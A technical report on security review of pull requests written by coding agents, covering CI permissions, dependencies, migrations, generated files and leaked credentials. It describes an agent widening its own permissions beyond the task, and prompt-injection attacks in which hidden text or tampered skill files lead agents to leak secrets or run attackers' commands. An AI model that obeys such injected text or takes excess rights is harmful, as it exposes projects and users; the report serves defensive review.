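# Security risks of agent-written code: inspecting permissions, dependencies, database migrations and generated files before merge

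## What a coding agent's pull request contains

A coding agent is a large language model in a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands to finish a software task. Earlier programming assistants only suggested the next line or function while a person typed. An agent's work usually reaches other people as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a repository (the shared store of a project's files and their history). The project's members can read and discuss the changes before accepting them. Most research on these pull requests looks at GitHub, a site that hosts repositories. A pull request can do what the developer asked and pass every test but still make the system less secure, and this is easy to miss in some kinds of change.

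### From the instruction to the merge

Suppose the developer of a small web shop tells an agent to let customers download their invoices as PDF files. The program around the model, called the harness, sends the model this instruction and a list of tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes what follows as a loop. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness executes it, sometimes only after asking the developer, then adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until the model replies that the task is complete. For each tool, the developer can set the harness to always allow it, ask each time or never allow it. Allowing everything leaves the developer free to do other work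 meanwhile, which is a large part of the attraction. Many repositories also contain standing instructions for agents, in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to what the model receives.

In the shop's code, the agent finds the page that shows an order and writes a function that lays out an invoice. The project can't produce PDFs, so the agent installs a package that can. This package is a dependency, outside code that the project uses, and it is recorded in two files. The manifest lists the packages the project requires, and the lockfile records the exact versions the package tool chose, along with their file hashes (fingerprints of the contents). To add invoice numbers, the agent writes a schema migration, a script that changes the structure of a database and often the data in it. It also reruns a tool that writes the code connecting the shop's web pages to its server.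 The output is a generated file, one that a tool produces from another source. Finally, because one of the tests has to store a sample PDF, the agent edits the CI workflow, the file that defines what an automation service builds, tests or deploys, and with which permissions.

The agent runs the tests, saves its edits as one or more commits (recorded steps in the project's history) and opens the pull request with a title and a description. GitHub displays the diff, a line-by-line view of what the change adds and removes, and the automation service runs the tests again on the proposed version. A project can make a test or a human approval a required check, which must pass before the change can be merged into the main code. Reviewers can also ask for changes. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) gives an example in which GitHub Copilot opened a pull request for an issue (a posted task or bug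 report), a human reviewer commented on it, and the agent replied and added a commit. After the merge, many projects put the new version into service automatically.

A second person may never look at an agent's pull request. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub repositories and found that 24.2% had a formal review and 39.7% had a review or comment from an account other than the author's. These shares probably understate how much people read, because pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appear under the developer's own name. A developer who studies the agent's work closely and then merges it leaves no review.

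### Four kinds of change that need their own inspection

Ordinary review works well enough for the invoice function, because if the function adds up a total wrongly, a test fails or a customer complains, and someone corrects it. Mistakes in the agent's other edits are harder to notice and correct.

A one-line change to a CI workflow can turn a job's read access to the repository into write access, and the tests pass either way. Excess permissions, unlike missing ones, cause no error, so nothing alerts the agent or the developer that the change has broken least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the rights its task needs. Access rules inside the application have the same problem, since a test that a customer can download her own invoice also passes if she can download everybody else's.

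A new dependency is often a single line in the manifest, but it brings in other people's code and any further packages that code needs. The project's tests exercise only the few functions the project calls. A schema migration can be just as short, with one statement removing a column and the years of data in it. Test databases usually start empty or with a few invented rows, so the statement succeeds there without deleting any real data. Generated files, such as lockfiles and compiled bundles, can change by thousands of lines at once. Few people read them, and a single altered line can make the project download from a different address.

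How far tests can reassure a reviewer depends partly on how much of the new code they run. In a study of 4,882 agent pull requests by Dipongkor and colleagues, cited in *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), existing tests ran 61.5% of the added executable lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. Where agents changed both code and tests, their tests raised the share in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. These figures overstate how well tests cover the four kinds of change in this report, because a manifest or a lockfile has no executable lines to count. The gap does not seem unique to agents, however. In the 95 Java repositories that Milanese and colleagues could build, they detected no difference between agent-supported and human pull requests in how well tests covered changes to the program itself.

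Reverting a merge restores only the old text of the files. Deleted database rows stay deleted unless someone kept a backup. If a malicious package sent a password to an attacker, the attacker still has it, and if customers' invoices were public for a week, someone may already have copied them.

A pull request's title is a poor guide to whether it contains such changes. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) breaks down the same 33,596 pull requests by purpose, and only 627 are labelled "build" and 411 "CI", about 3% together. But each pull request has only one label, so the invoice task would be counted among the 14,450 new features even though it contains all four kinds of change. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues searched titles and descriptions for security terms, checked the hits by hand and confirmed 1,293 security-related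 pull requests, roughly 4%. That count includes only changes that mention security, and a pull request that expands a permission by accident will seldom mention it.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), which treats the security review of pull requests as a formal problem, allows for flaws that are not visible in the diff because the decisive code is elsewhere in the repository and has not changed. For example, every line of the new download page may be harmless, but the page is still open to everyone if the shop's old login check covers only a fixed list of addresses that doesn't include it.

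### Harm before the merge

Most of the damage described so far happens only after the merge or the release that follows, but some can happen earlier. Many package tools run a package's own scripts during installation, so when the agent installed the PDF package, a stranger's code may have run on the developer's machine with access to the developer's files and passwords. An agent's commands take effect immediately, so an agent with credentials for the live database can delete it before any pull request exists. The automation service also often runs the proposed code before anyone has approved it.

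Closing the pull request reverses none of this, and reading the pull request may not reveal it. Robbes and colleagues point out that commits and pull requests hold only the final output of an agent's work. The original instruction is usually missing, unless the task came from a public issue. Codex records its prompts and tool calls in detail and links to the record from the pull request, but opening the link requires a login on OpenAI's servers. A reviewer who suspects that something went wrong during the work has to ask the developer for the logs and, if the agent had access to secrets, ask for those secrets to be replaced.

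### Mistakes, attacks and human collaborators

When a pull request contains a dangerous change, the cause is often bad code written by the agent. An agent may widen a permission because a command failed without it, or remove a column that looked unused. In these cases no one intended harm, and narrower rights or a clearer instruction would have prevented the change.

In other cases, the problem depended on something an attacker supplied, either outside code or text that the agent took as an instruction. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined hidden text on GitHub addressed to AI systems and classed 43 cases as attacks. Of these, 44% tried to steal the agent's secrets. One used a forged "instruction update" to tell an issue-labelling agent to call an external server and print its environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. Another 37% tried to divert the agent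 to a different task, for example through a feature request containing a hidden backdoor, which would have arrived as an ordinary-looking change. The study found far more defensive texts (345), such as notes telling agents to leave alone a section meant for humans. Six of the attacks also sent their data to services that security researchers favour for harmless demonstrations. The study shows that people attempt these attacks on prominent projects, but it provides little evidence of how often they succeed.

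Attackers can also tamper with an agent's instruction files. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) concerns skill files, which tell an agent when and how to use its tools. In its central scenario, a developer makes a routine request to set up a staging environment (a test copy of the live system), and the agent reads a tampered skill file that leads it to run the attacker's command. The harm again occurs before the merge, and the diff may contain no trace of it.

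A person working alongside the agent may also add a commit containing a password to the same pull request. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) sorted 71,677 agent pull requests by the names in their commits. About two thirds had at least one author and one committer whose name did not match a known bot, and about one third had only bots. This is weak evidence of who wrote what, since some agents commit under human-looking names and nobody has checked the sorting by hand. It is still reason enough not to assume that an agent wrote everything found in its pull request. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) searched agent pull requests for security smells, which are patterns that signal risk without proving an exploitable flaw, and accordingly treated who had introduced the flagged secrets as a separate question.

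Whether a flaw comes from a mistake or an attack hardly matters to the decision to merge. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* has the reviewer treat everything in the pull request as untrusted, including comments, documentation and tests, because a reviewer cannot infer the author's intent. The cause does affect the follow-up, since correcting the line may be enough after a mistake, while an attack calls for a search through whatever else the agent touched.

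### The scale, and the dataset behind most field studies

Google stated in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) cites this among the figures that companies use to justify adoption. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. Both companies make coding agents, and their self-reported figures have different denominators, new code for Google and merged code for Anthropic. An outside study also points to wide use, though it measures the share of projects rather than the share of code. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of coding agents in 71.83% of GitHub projects created after late August 2025, against 26.46% of older ones.

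Public knowledge of what agent pull requests contain comes largely from one dataset, AIDev, which Li, Zhang and Hassan assembled from public GitHub data. They report that it contains 932,791 pull requests from five agents up to 1 August 2025. Most studies use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). For this subset, the dataset also includes the diffs, reviews and comments. GitHub has no field that records whether an agent wrote a pull request, so the dataset relies on marks that the tools leave. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) lists the search terms.

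| Agent | Mark that identifies its pull requests | Account that opens them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name begins with "codex/" | The developer's |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name begins with "copilot/", and the login name matches | A bot's |
| Cursor | Branch name begins with "cursor/" | The developer's |
| Devin | The author is Devin's bot account | A bot's |
| Claude Code | The text contains "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | The developer's |

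These marks identify an agent's work only when they are left in place. A developer can switch off the co-author line or rename the branch, and Robbes and colleagues found guidance files that forbid the agent to sign its commits. This method undercounts Claude Code the most. They estimate that it was the most widely adopted agent in October 2025, yet the first version of AIDev held 1,509 of its pull requests and 411,621 from Codex. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) notes that a repository enters the dataset because an agent has been active there, so the dataset is not a random sample of GitHub.

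Averages over all agents can mislead. In the expanded dataset that Yu and colleagues used, pull requests with a co-author line had a merge rate 21.8 percentage points lower than those without. Codex supplied half the data, had a high merge rate and almost never used the line. With Codex excluded, the merge rate was 23.7 points higher for pull requests with the line. A pooled figure for the security of agent-written code could mislead in the same way.

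The most serious limitation of AIDev is its age. Its curated pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, and the makers of all five agents have since moved to newer models, so rates measured on it describe the agents of that period. Newer models may make fewer mistakes per task, but developers also give them larger tasks and wider permissions, so it isn't clear whether the risk per pull request has risen or fallen. The ways a pull request can cause harm have changed much less, because they depend on databases, package tools and access rights rather than on the model.

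*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) cites AIDev's August 2025 cutoff as a reason for building a newer dataset. Yu and colleagues' version of AIDev runs to October 2025 and adds Google's agent Jules. Milanese and colleagues' dataset covers 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories up to April 2026. Agents were involved in 18,375 of those pull requests.

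The newer evidence on code quality is conflicting. Xia and Miller followed 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and found that agents' code needed corrective changes at a 46% higher rate than human code and introduced more security weaknesses and vulnerable dependencies. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number from people, using data from Python projects up to November 2025. It found that agents' work was comparable to or less prone to defects than people's, though most differences were not statistically significant. Xia and Miller measured later corrections to individual lines, while the other study measured commits that introduced bugs. Only Xia and Miller scanned specifically for security flaws, and neither study set out to count widened permissions or destructive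 migrations.

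## Sorting the changed files by risk

GitHub lists a pull request's files alphabetically by path, an order unrelated to risk. In the invoice pull request, the CI workflow appears near the top only because its folder, .github, starts with a dot. The code that controls who may download an invoice appears much later, after hundreds of lines of generated code. A security inspection therefore starts by sorting the changed files by the harm a change to each could do.

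### How file order affects reviewers

Reviewers find fewer problems in files further down the list. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 developers reviewed changes with planted defects. The developers were 64% less likely to find a defect in the last file than in the first, and they spent less time on the last file. Elsewhere, the paper says they were 64% more likely to find the defect in the first file. That would make them only about 39% less likely to find it in the last, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

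For their own study, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 1,355 developers, so the results show what reviewers think rather than where they look. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical order optimal, though 42.4% followed it. When asked whether file order had ever affected their ability to find bugs, 63.9% answered "yes" or "maybe", but only about 8% answered "yes". In written answers, some described going through trivial or generated files to reach the important ones. Only 2.8% complained about the review tools, often criticising GitHub for collapsing large files. This matters for security because GitHub shows a collapsed file as a single line that a reviewer can easily scroll past.

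Agent-written changes make it harder for reviewers to decide where to look. Participants in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a design study of multi-file changes written by language models, complained that a model presents all parts of a change the same way, even though it may be far more confident about some than others. Reviewers then have to check everything with equal care or find another way to decide which parts need the most attention.

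### Listing the files and choosing a treatment

The command `git diff --numstat main...invoice-pdf` lists every changed file without collapsing any, and gives the number of lines added and removed in each. The three dots compare the branch with the point where it split from `main`, so later changes to `main` don't appear. Replacing `--numstat` with `--name-status` shows whether the branch added, modified, renamed or deleted each file, and `--summary` shows changes of file mode, such as a text file that has become executable. Deletions belong on the list too, since removing a test or a scanner's settings can do as much harm as adding a bad line.

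Each file then gets one of three treatments:

- **Read line by line.** This suits short files in which any line can grant a right, bring in outside code or destroy data.
- **Regenerate.** For a file that a tool wrote, the reviewer runs the tool again and compares the results, because nobody can judge 800 lines of version numbers and hashes by eye.
- **Leave to automated checks.** Tests and scanners handle the remaining files. Someone may still review these for correctness, but they don't get the line-by-line security reading.

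### Path patterns and the risk each signals

A file's path is a good first clue to its purpose because many tools look for their files in fixed places. For example, GitHub runs a workflow only if it is in .github/workflows. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, sorted files by path with fixed rules and no language model, after studying the most common names among 368,000 file paths. The rules run in order, and the first match decides the file's category. They check first for unmistakable infrastructure (workflows, container recipes, cloud definitions), then tests, then automation scripts and folders such as terraform/, and finally application code and everything else.

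They wanted to measure how infrastructure changes affect merging, and two of their choices would be mistakes in a security inspection. They class lockfiles, like documentation, as routine maintenance. They also check for tests before scripts, so a shell script in a test folder counts as a test, even though the automation service may run it with the same rights as any other script. The table below also applies its rules in order, but it uses different groups.

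| Path pattern | What a change there can do | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| `.github/workflows/`, `action.yml`, `.gitlab-ci.yml`, `Jenkinsfile` | Run commands with the project's credentials or widen a job's permissions | Read |
| `CODEOWNERS`, `.gitattributes`, scanner and linter settings | Weaken the inspection, for example by marking a file as generated so that GitHub collapses it | Read |
| `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `.claude/`, `.cursor/`, `.mcp.json` | Change the instructions or rights of the next agent | Read |
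| `Dockerfile*`, `docker-compose*`, `k8s/`, `helm/` | Run a program as administrator, open a port or change the base software | Read |
| `*.tf`, `cdk.json`, `iam/` | Grant cloud roles or make storage public | Read |
| `.env*`, `*.pem`, `*.key`, `config/` | Expose passwords, turn on debug modes or turn off encryption | Read |
| `migrations/`, `*.sql`, `schema.prisma` | Delete data or change who may read which rows | Read |
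| `auth/`, `middleware/`, `routes/`, `*.rules` | Open a page or a record to the wrong users | Read |
| `package.json`, `pyproject.toml`, `requirements*.txt`, `go.mod`, `.npmrc` | Bring in outside code or change where packages come from | Read |
| `package-lock.json`, `yarn.lock`, `poetry.lock`, `go.sum` | Swap a package's version, address or hash | Regenerate |
| `dist/`, `*.min.js`, `*_pb2.py`, `generated/` | Hide a hand-made edit in text that nobody reads | Regenerate |
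| `*.sh`, `scripts/`, `Makefile`, `setup.py`, `conftest.py` | Run commands on developers' machines or in the automation service | Read |
| `tests/`, `spec/` | Remove or weaken a check | Automated checks, after a look for deleted or skipped tests |
| Other source code in `src/` or `app/` | Contain ordinary flaws in program logic | Automated checks and ordinary review |
| `docs/`, images, translations | Little, unless a tool or an agent takes the text as instructions | Automated checks |

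A file that matches none of the patterns should go into the group to read, because an unfamiliar name may belong to a tool the list doesn't cover. Each project will have its own names to add. If the project stores the patterns in the repository, the reviewer should use the copy in the main branch, since the pull request could have edited its own copy. The same patterns can also go in the CODEOWNERS file, which GitHub uses to request reviews from named people when certain files change.

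The infrastructure rows rarely take long to check. In Soualhi and Suleiman's two datasets of merged agent pull requests from June and July 2025, only 9% to 10% touched infrastructure, and about half of those also changed application code. When one of these mixed pull requests changed just one infrastructure file, it was usually a CI workflow. Reviewers can easily miss such a file if the rest of the change is about something else.

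Many of these mixed changes also merge without visible review. In matched samples, 43.1% of 687 mixed pull requests from AIDev and 56.2% of 80 from the other dataset merged with no comment or review from another person, typically in about half an hour. Agent pull requests that included infrastructure changes received slightly more review than those that didn't in the first dataset and less in the second, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Some developers may have checked their own agents' work without recording it, but that doesn't explain the missing reviews for outside contributors, who can't merge their own changes. Among outside contributors' pull requests of all kinds, 63.6% of those from agents received a review, compared with 82.7% of those from humans. Someone with write access must have merged the rest, perhaps after checking them without leaving a record.

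*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, Meta's more elaborate sorting system, which decides which changes can merge without a human reviewer. For changes written by people, RADAR first excludes those that touch listed paths or contain listed phrases. A statistical model then scores the risk of each remaining change, and a language model reviews the change. The language model may approve only if it places every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk disqualifies the change.

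RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Meta reports that developers reverted these at a third of the rate of other changes, and that they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But the system selects the safest changes, so the rates would be lower even if its review added nothing. In an example from the paper, using the risk score to flag the riskiest 10% of changes misses 40% of those that cause incidents. Because the score mainly predicts production incidents, it may also be a poor guide to excess permissions, which cause no incident until someone abuses them. A fixed list of paths doesn't depend on the score.

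### What the high-risk paths contained

The most detailed evidence on these files comes from Sakib and colleagues' study of AIDev, published in July 2026. They examined only lines added to high-risk paths, meaning CI settings, infrastructure definitions, shell scripts and files likely to hold secrets. This gave them 16,112 file changes in 4,022 pull requests. Two language models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, labelled the category and severity of every security smell they found. A smell counted if either model reported it.

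To test the method, people labelled 376 of the changes by hand. Of the models' findings, 90.8% agreed with the human labels (precision), and the models found 77.5% of what the people had found (recall). The models had more misses than false positives, so the published rates are probably a little low, judged against the human labels. The method also keeps only added lines, so it can miss problems caused by deletions, such as an agent removing the line that limits a workflow's permissions.

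The models flagged 1,563 pull requests, or 38.9%, and found 8,701 smells in total.

| Category | Examples | Smells | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain integrity | Version labels that can later point to other code, unpinned installs | 7,160 | 82.3% |
| Excess privileges | Containers running as administrator, broad CI permissions | 835 | 9.6% |
| Secrets and identity | Hard-coded keys and tokens | 294 | 3.4% |
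| Missing hardening | Debug modes, secrets written to logs | 163 | 1.9% |
| Open network access | Services open to every address, public-access flags | 153 | 1.8% |
| Unencrypted transport | Disabled encryption, weak ciphers | 96 | 1.1% |

The 38.9% therefore largely measures how often projects use outside code without pinning it. This is a weakness, but it causes harm only if someone later replaces the code behind the label. Nearly all the smells that the models rated critical (99.6%) were hard-coded credentials. People leave versions unpinned too, and the study has no human comparison group, so it can't show that agents do this more often.

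Pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines had a flag rate of 53.6%. Smells have more places to occur in a larger change, so the rate doesn't mean that each line is worse. It is still a reason to ask for large changes to be split up, with the infrastructure in its own pull request. The rate also varied by agent, from 34.9% for Codex to 45.5% for Copilot, and by the repository's main language, from 31.8% for Python to 55.3% for JavaScript.

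The researchers' poster gives a flag rate of 87.6% for CI and Docker files, but a blog summary of Sakib and colleagues' full paper gives much lower rates of 36.3% for GitHub workflows, 36.4% for Dockerfiles (the build instructions for containers) and 2.2% for application settings. The 87.6% may instead be the share of all flagged files that were CI or Docker files. Either way, the smells are concentrated in workflows and Dockerfiles, so these belong in the group to read line by line. The lower figures are the safer guide to how often a given file has a problem.

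### Why published rates disagree

Other studies give very different figures for security problems in agent pull requests. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) examined 4,762 "silent" pull requests, which projects merged or closed without comments, and found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found a security smell in only 2.9% of agent pull requests. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports a test by the vendor DryRun Security in which 87% of pull requests had at least one vulnerability.

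| Source | Sample | What it counted | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakib and colleagues | 4,022 agent pull requests that touched high-risk paths | Any smell in the added lines of those files | Two language models, results pooled | 38.9% flagged |
| Hasan and colleagues | 4,762 silent agent pull requests in Python projects, 4,557 of them from Codex | Vulnerabilities in the whole repository before and after | Semgrep (a code scanner) with Python rules | 98.53% with no net change |
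| Kraishan | 8,933 pull requests by agents and people | Eight classes of smell in added Python, JavaScript and TypeScript lines | Text patterns | 2.9% for agents, 4.6% for people |
| Help Net Security, on DryRun | 30 agent pull requests for two applications built from scratch | Any vulnerability found | The vendor's own scanner | 87% (26 of 30) |

Much of the disagreement comes from which files each study examined. If an agent adds a workflow step that references third-party code by a movable version label, Sakib and colleagues' models would flag it as a supply-chain smell. Hasan and colleagues' Python rules don't apply to workflow files, and Kraishan analysed only three programming languages, so neither would count it. The first three rows all draw on AIDev, so the same pull request could be flagged in one study and clean in another.

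The choice of denominator matters just as much. Sakib and colleagues needed diffs, so they probably drew their sample from AIDev's curated subset of 33,596 pull requests. If so, the 1,563 flagged pull requests are 4.7% of the subset, which is close to Kraishan's figure, although the two studies looked for mostly different things. The 4.7% is also a minimum, because nobody examined the other files for the same smells.

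Hasan and colleagues' 98.53% may overstate how many silent pull requests were safe. A pull request that removes one vulnerability and adds another counts as no net change, even if the new one is worse. Among accepted Codex pull requests, for instance, 1.21% introduced one class of weakness and 1.10% fixed the same class. Many changes also don't touch code that the scanner's rules cover. DryRun's 87% is biased toward finding problems, because an application built from scratch needs logins, access rules and data storage within a few pull requests. Its sample is also tiny, and DryRun sells the tool that found the problems.

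These figures don't settle whether agents are worse than people. Kraishan's comparison favours the agents overall, though Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, about twice the human one. Its pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people. By contrast, in *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of developers' recorded sessions with coding agents, Semgrep found that commits written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits. The two studies differ in unit, tool and projects, so they may both be right about their own samples. Reviewers can use these rates as a guide to where each method finds problems, but none of them gives the chance that a particular pull request is dangerous.

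### Hard-coded credentials

A file's path is least useful for finding passwords and keys, because people and agents can paste them into any file. Sakib and colleagues labelled 272 of the flagged credentials and judged 74, or 27.2%, to be genuine. The rest only looked like secrets, as placeholders do. The 74 genuine credentials appeared in at most 1.8% of the pull requests in the sample, but a single working key may be enough for an attacker to get into a live system.

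People had introduced 50 of the 74 genuine credentials (67.6%), and agents the other 24. Sakib and colleagues suggest that developers may become less vigilant when working with agents. The data don't test this, because they include no pull requests from people working alone. Developers also have more credentials to leak, because they set up accounts and copy keys into settings files. Kraishan found credential smells in 2.2% of human pull requests and 0.9% of agent ones, which fits this simpler explanation.

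Bots and human reviewers missed 60 of the 74 (81.1%) before integration. The poster's chart labels these 60 "silently removed", so someone may have noticed a few and removed them without comment. The chart attributes all the warnings about the other 14 to tools, most often Qodo, GitHub Advanced Security or Copilot.

A search for credentials has to cover every commit in the pull request, because the final diff won't show a key that one commit added and a later one removed. The command `git log -p main..invoice-pdf` prints each commit's changes, and scanners such as gitleaks can search the history automatically. False alarms are the main difficulty. If only about a quarter of the hits are genuine, as in this study, reviewers may soon stop checking them. A genuine credential needs replacing at once, whether or not the pull request merges. In a public repository, anyone could have copied it once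 the developer pushed the commit. Combining the commits into one at the merge doesn't remove the credential, since GitHub keeps the original commits available through the pull request.

### A 42-file example

Suppose the agent's invoice pull request changes 42 files and 1,900 lines. Sorting them by path gives the following groups.

| Files | Number of files | Changed lines | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
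| `package-lock.json` | 1 | 780 | Regenerate |
| `src/generated/` | 9 | 410 | Regenerate |
| Other application code in `src/` | 14 | 303 | Automated checks and ordinary review |
| `tests/` | 8 | 265 | Automated checks |
| `docs/` and translations | 4 | 96 | Automated checks |
| `src/routes/` | 2 | 18 | Read |
| `db/migrations/` | 1 | 14 | Read |
| `.github/workflows/test.yml` | 1 | 6 | Read |
| `Dockerfile` | 1 | 6 | Read |
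| `package.json` | 1 | 2 | Read |

If the regenerated files match, nobody needs to read two of the groups by eye, which together account for 1,190 lines. The files to read contain 46 lines, about 2% of the total. GitHub lists the files alphabetically, so the two-line change to package.json appears directly below the 780 lines of the lockfile, and the routes come after all nine generated files.

Several of the 46 lines may be risky. The workflow now gives its job write access to the repository, apparently so that it can store a sample PDF. The Dockerfile installs fonts but no longer has the line that stopped the program from running as administrator. The migration adds a column for invoice numbers and drops an old reference column. The routes let a logged-in customer fetch an invoice by its number, with no visible check that it belongs to that customer. In package.json, one line adds the PDF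 package and the other defines a command called sample-pdf.

The workflow runs that command, which starts a 12-line script in the test folder. The script will run with the job's new write access, so the reviewer moves it to the group of files to read, which now has 58 lines. Reviewers need to follow such references because a file's path doesn't show which other files call its code.

The reviewer then searches the rest of the hand-written files for words such as "password", "token", "eval" and "DROP", and for unencrypted web addresses. The search finds a translated message about resetting a password and a payment-service key in a test file. The developer had added the key while trying out the download by hand. The reviewer asks her to replace it, then checks the earlier commits for other keys.

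The last file the reviewer needs is outside the 42 changed files and contains the shop's old login check, which may not cover the new invoice page.

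## Permissions of pipelines, containers, cloud roles and the agent itself

The CI workflow and the Dockerfile, two of the short files in the invoice pull request, set what a program may do while it runs. Infrastructure code does the same for cloud services, and a settings file does it for the agent. Allowing everything is often the quickest way to clear an access error. The excess permissions cause no errors, so an agent that keeps trying until the errors stop gets no signal that they are there.

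### Comparing the rights before and after

The reviewer lists the effective rights before and after the change, names the task that needs each new right, and asks the author to remove any right without a task. The task should be specific enough to identify one right and where it is used, such as "the last step posts a comment on the pull request" rather than "the tests need it". If nobody can say what a right is for, the author can remove it and run the job again. A missing right causes an error only when the run reaches the step that needs it, so a monthly release job may not fail until the next release.

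The diff alone rarely shows the effective permissions, because they also depend on settings and files that the pull request doesn't change. A run's permissions often depend on a file other than the one presented for approval. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) found that, in 20 public repositories, 296 of the 542 commits that changed a file the run reads left the approved file untouched.

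| What receives the rights | Lines to look for | What else affects the rights | Where to see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow job | `permissions`, `on`, `secrets` | The repository's default token setting, and whether the pull request comes from a fork (a copy of the repository under another account) | The "Set up job" part of the run's log |
| Container | `USER`, `privileged`, mounted folders | The base image, and the Compose or Kubernetes settings that start the container | `docker image inspect`, or `id` inside the container |
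| Cloud role | `Action`, `Resource`, `Principal` | Other policies attached to the role | `terraform plan` and the provider's policy simulator |
| Coding agent | `allow`, `deny`, `sandbox` | The developer's personal settings and the company's | The agent's own list of rules (`/permissions` in Claude Code) |

### The workflow token

When GitHub starts a workflow job, it creates a credential called GITHUB_TOKEN. The job uses this token to read or change the repository, and the token expires when the job ends. The `permissions` key sets the token's access to read, write or none for each scope, such as `contents` (the code) or `pull-requests`. Any scope the key doesn't list gets no access (GitHub, 2021). The key can apply to the whole workflow or to one job.

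A workflow without a `permissions` key gets the repository's default. GitHub (2023) made that default read-only for new organisations and repositories, but existing ones kept their old setting, which often gave every job write access. Deleting a `permissions` block can therefore widen a job's rights in one repository and narrow them in another. Many projects never changed the setting, and GitHub has since reported that a significant number of workflows still run with write access to everything when they don't need it.

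A job with write access to `contents` can change the code. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) lists what an attacker could do with write access to the other scopes. With `packages`, a job can replace a published package, and with `security-events` it can suppress vulnerability alerts. With `pull-requests`, it can approve a pull request, possibly the one that gave it that permission.

All the steps in a job share its token, including any third-party actions (reusable components that a workflow calls). Moazen and colleagues give the example of a workflow that checks Markdown files. Its first step fetches the code, the second works out which files changed, and the third posts its findings on the pull request. Only the third needs write access to pull requests, but the second has it too. The second step is an action called tj-actions/changed-files, which attackers compromised in March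 2025 by redirecting its version labels. The compromised action printed credentials into the logs of projects that used it, and the attack affected an estimated 23,000 repositories.

Moazen and colleagues examined 12,915 jobs from the most-starred repositories on GitHub and classed 46.3% as overprivileged. They judge permissions step by step, so the figure probably includes jobs whose permissions fit the job as a whole but exceed what one of its steps needs. An earlier study they cite, by Koishybayev and colleagues, found that 99.8% of workflows had write access where read access would do. Moazen and colleagues' own system, Granite, keeps the token away from the steps and forwards only the requests that a policy allows for each step. It removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it and slowed steps by 7.9% on average. But Granite needs self-hosted machines, so most projects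 will have to put the step that writes into a separate job instead.

**A workflow cut to read access plus one scope**

In the invoice pull request, the agent changed the shop's test job from having only `contents: read` to `permissions: write-all`. The job now fetches the code, runs the tests, creates a sample PDF, stores it as an artifact (a file that GitHub keeps with the run) and posts a link to it on the pull request.

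| Scope | Before | Agent's version | Task that needs it | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `contents` | Read | Write | Fetching the code, which needs only read access | Read |
| `pull-requests` | None | Write | Posting the link | Write |
| `packages`, `deployments`, `security-events` and the rest | None | Write | None | None |

Storing the artifact needs no scope, because GitHub uses a separate credential for it. The reviewer asks for these lines instead:

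```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  pull-requests: write
```

This is much narrower, but the script that creates the PDF comes from the pull request itself and still runs with a token that can approve pull requests. The reviewer therefore asks the author to move the comment into a second job with `pull-requests: write` and leave the test job with `contents: read`. The second job needs only the address of the run, so the split takes little work. GitHub's *Secure use reference* also describes a setting that stops workflows from creating or approving pull requests. For jobs that never use the token, Mozilla's *GitHub/Repository Security/GitHub Workflows & Actions* recommends `permissions: {}`, which removes all the access that can be removed. It also recommends `persist-credentials: false` on the step that fetches the code, so that the token isn't left where later steps can find it.

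### Workflow triggers

The `on` lines of a workflow list the events that start it, and the event affects which rights the job gets. With `pull_request`, GitHub runs the pull request's own version of the workflow file. Since a stranger may have written that version, GitHub gives pull requests from forks a read-only token and withholds the project's secrets. An agent that works with a maintainer's credentials usually pushes its branch to the repository itself, where these limits don't apply. In the shop, the first test run therefore used the `write-all` token before the reviewer had seen the diff.

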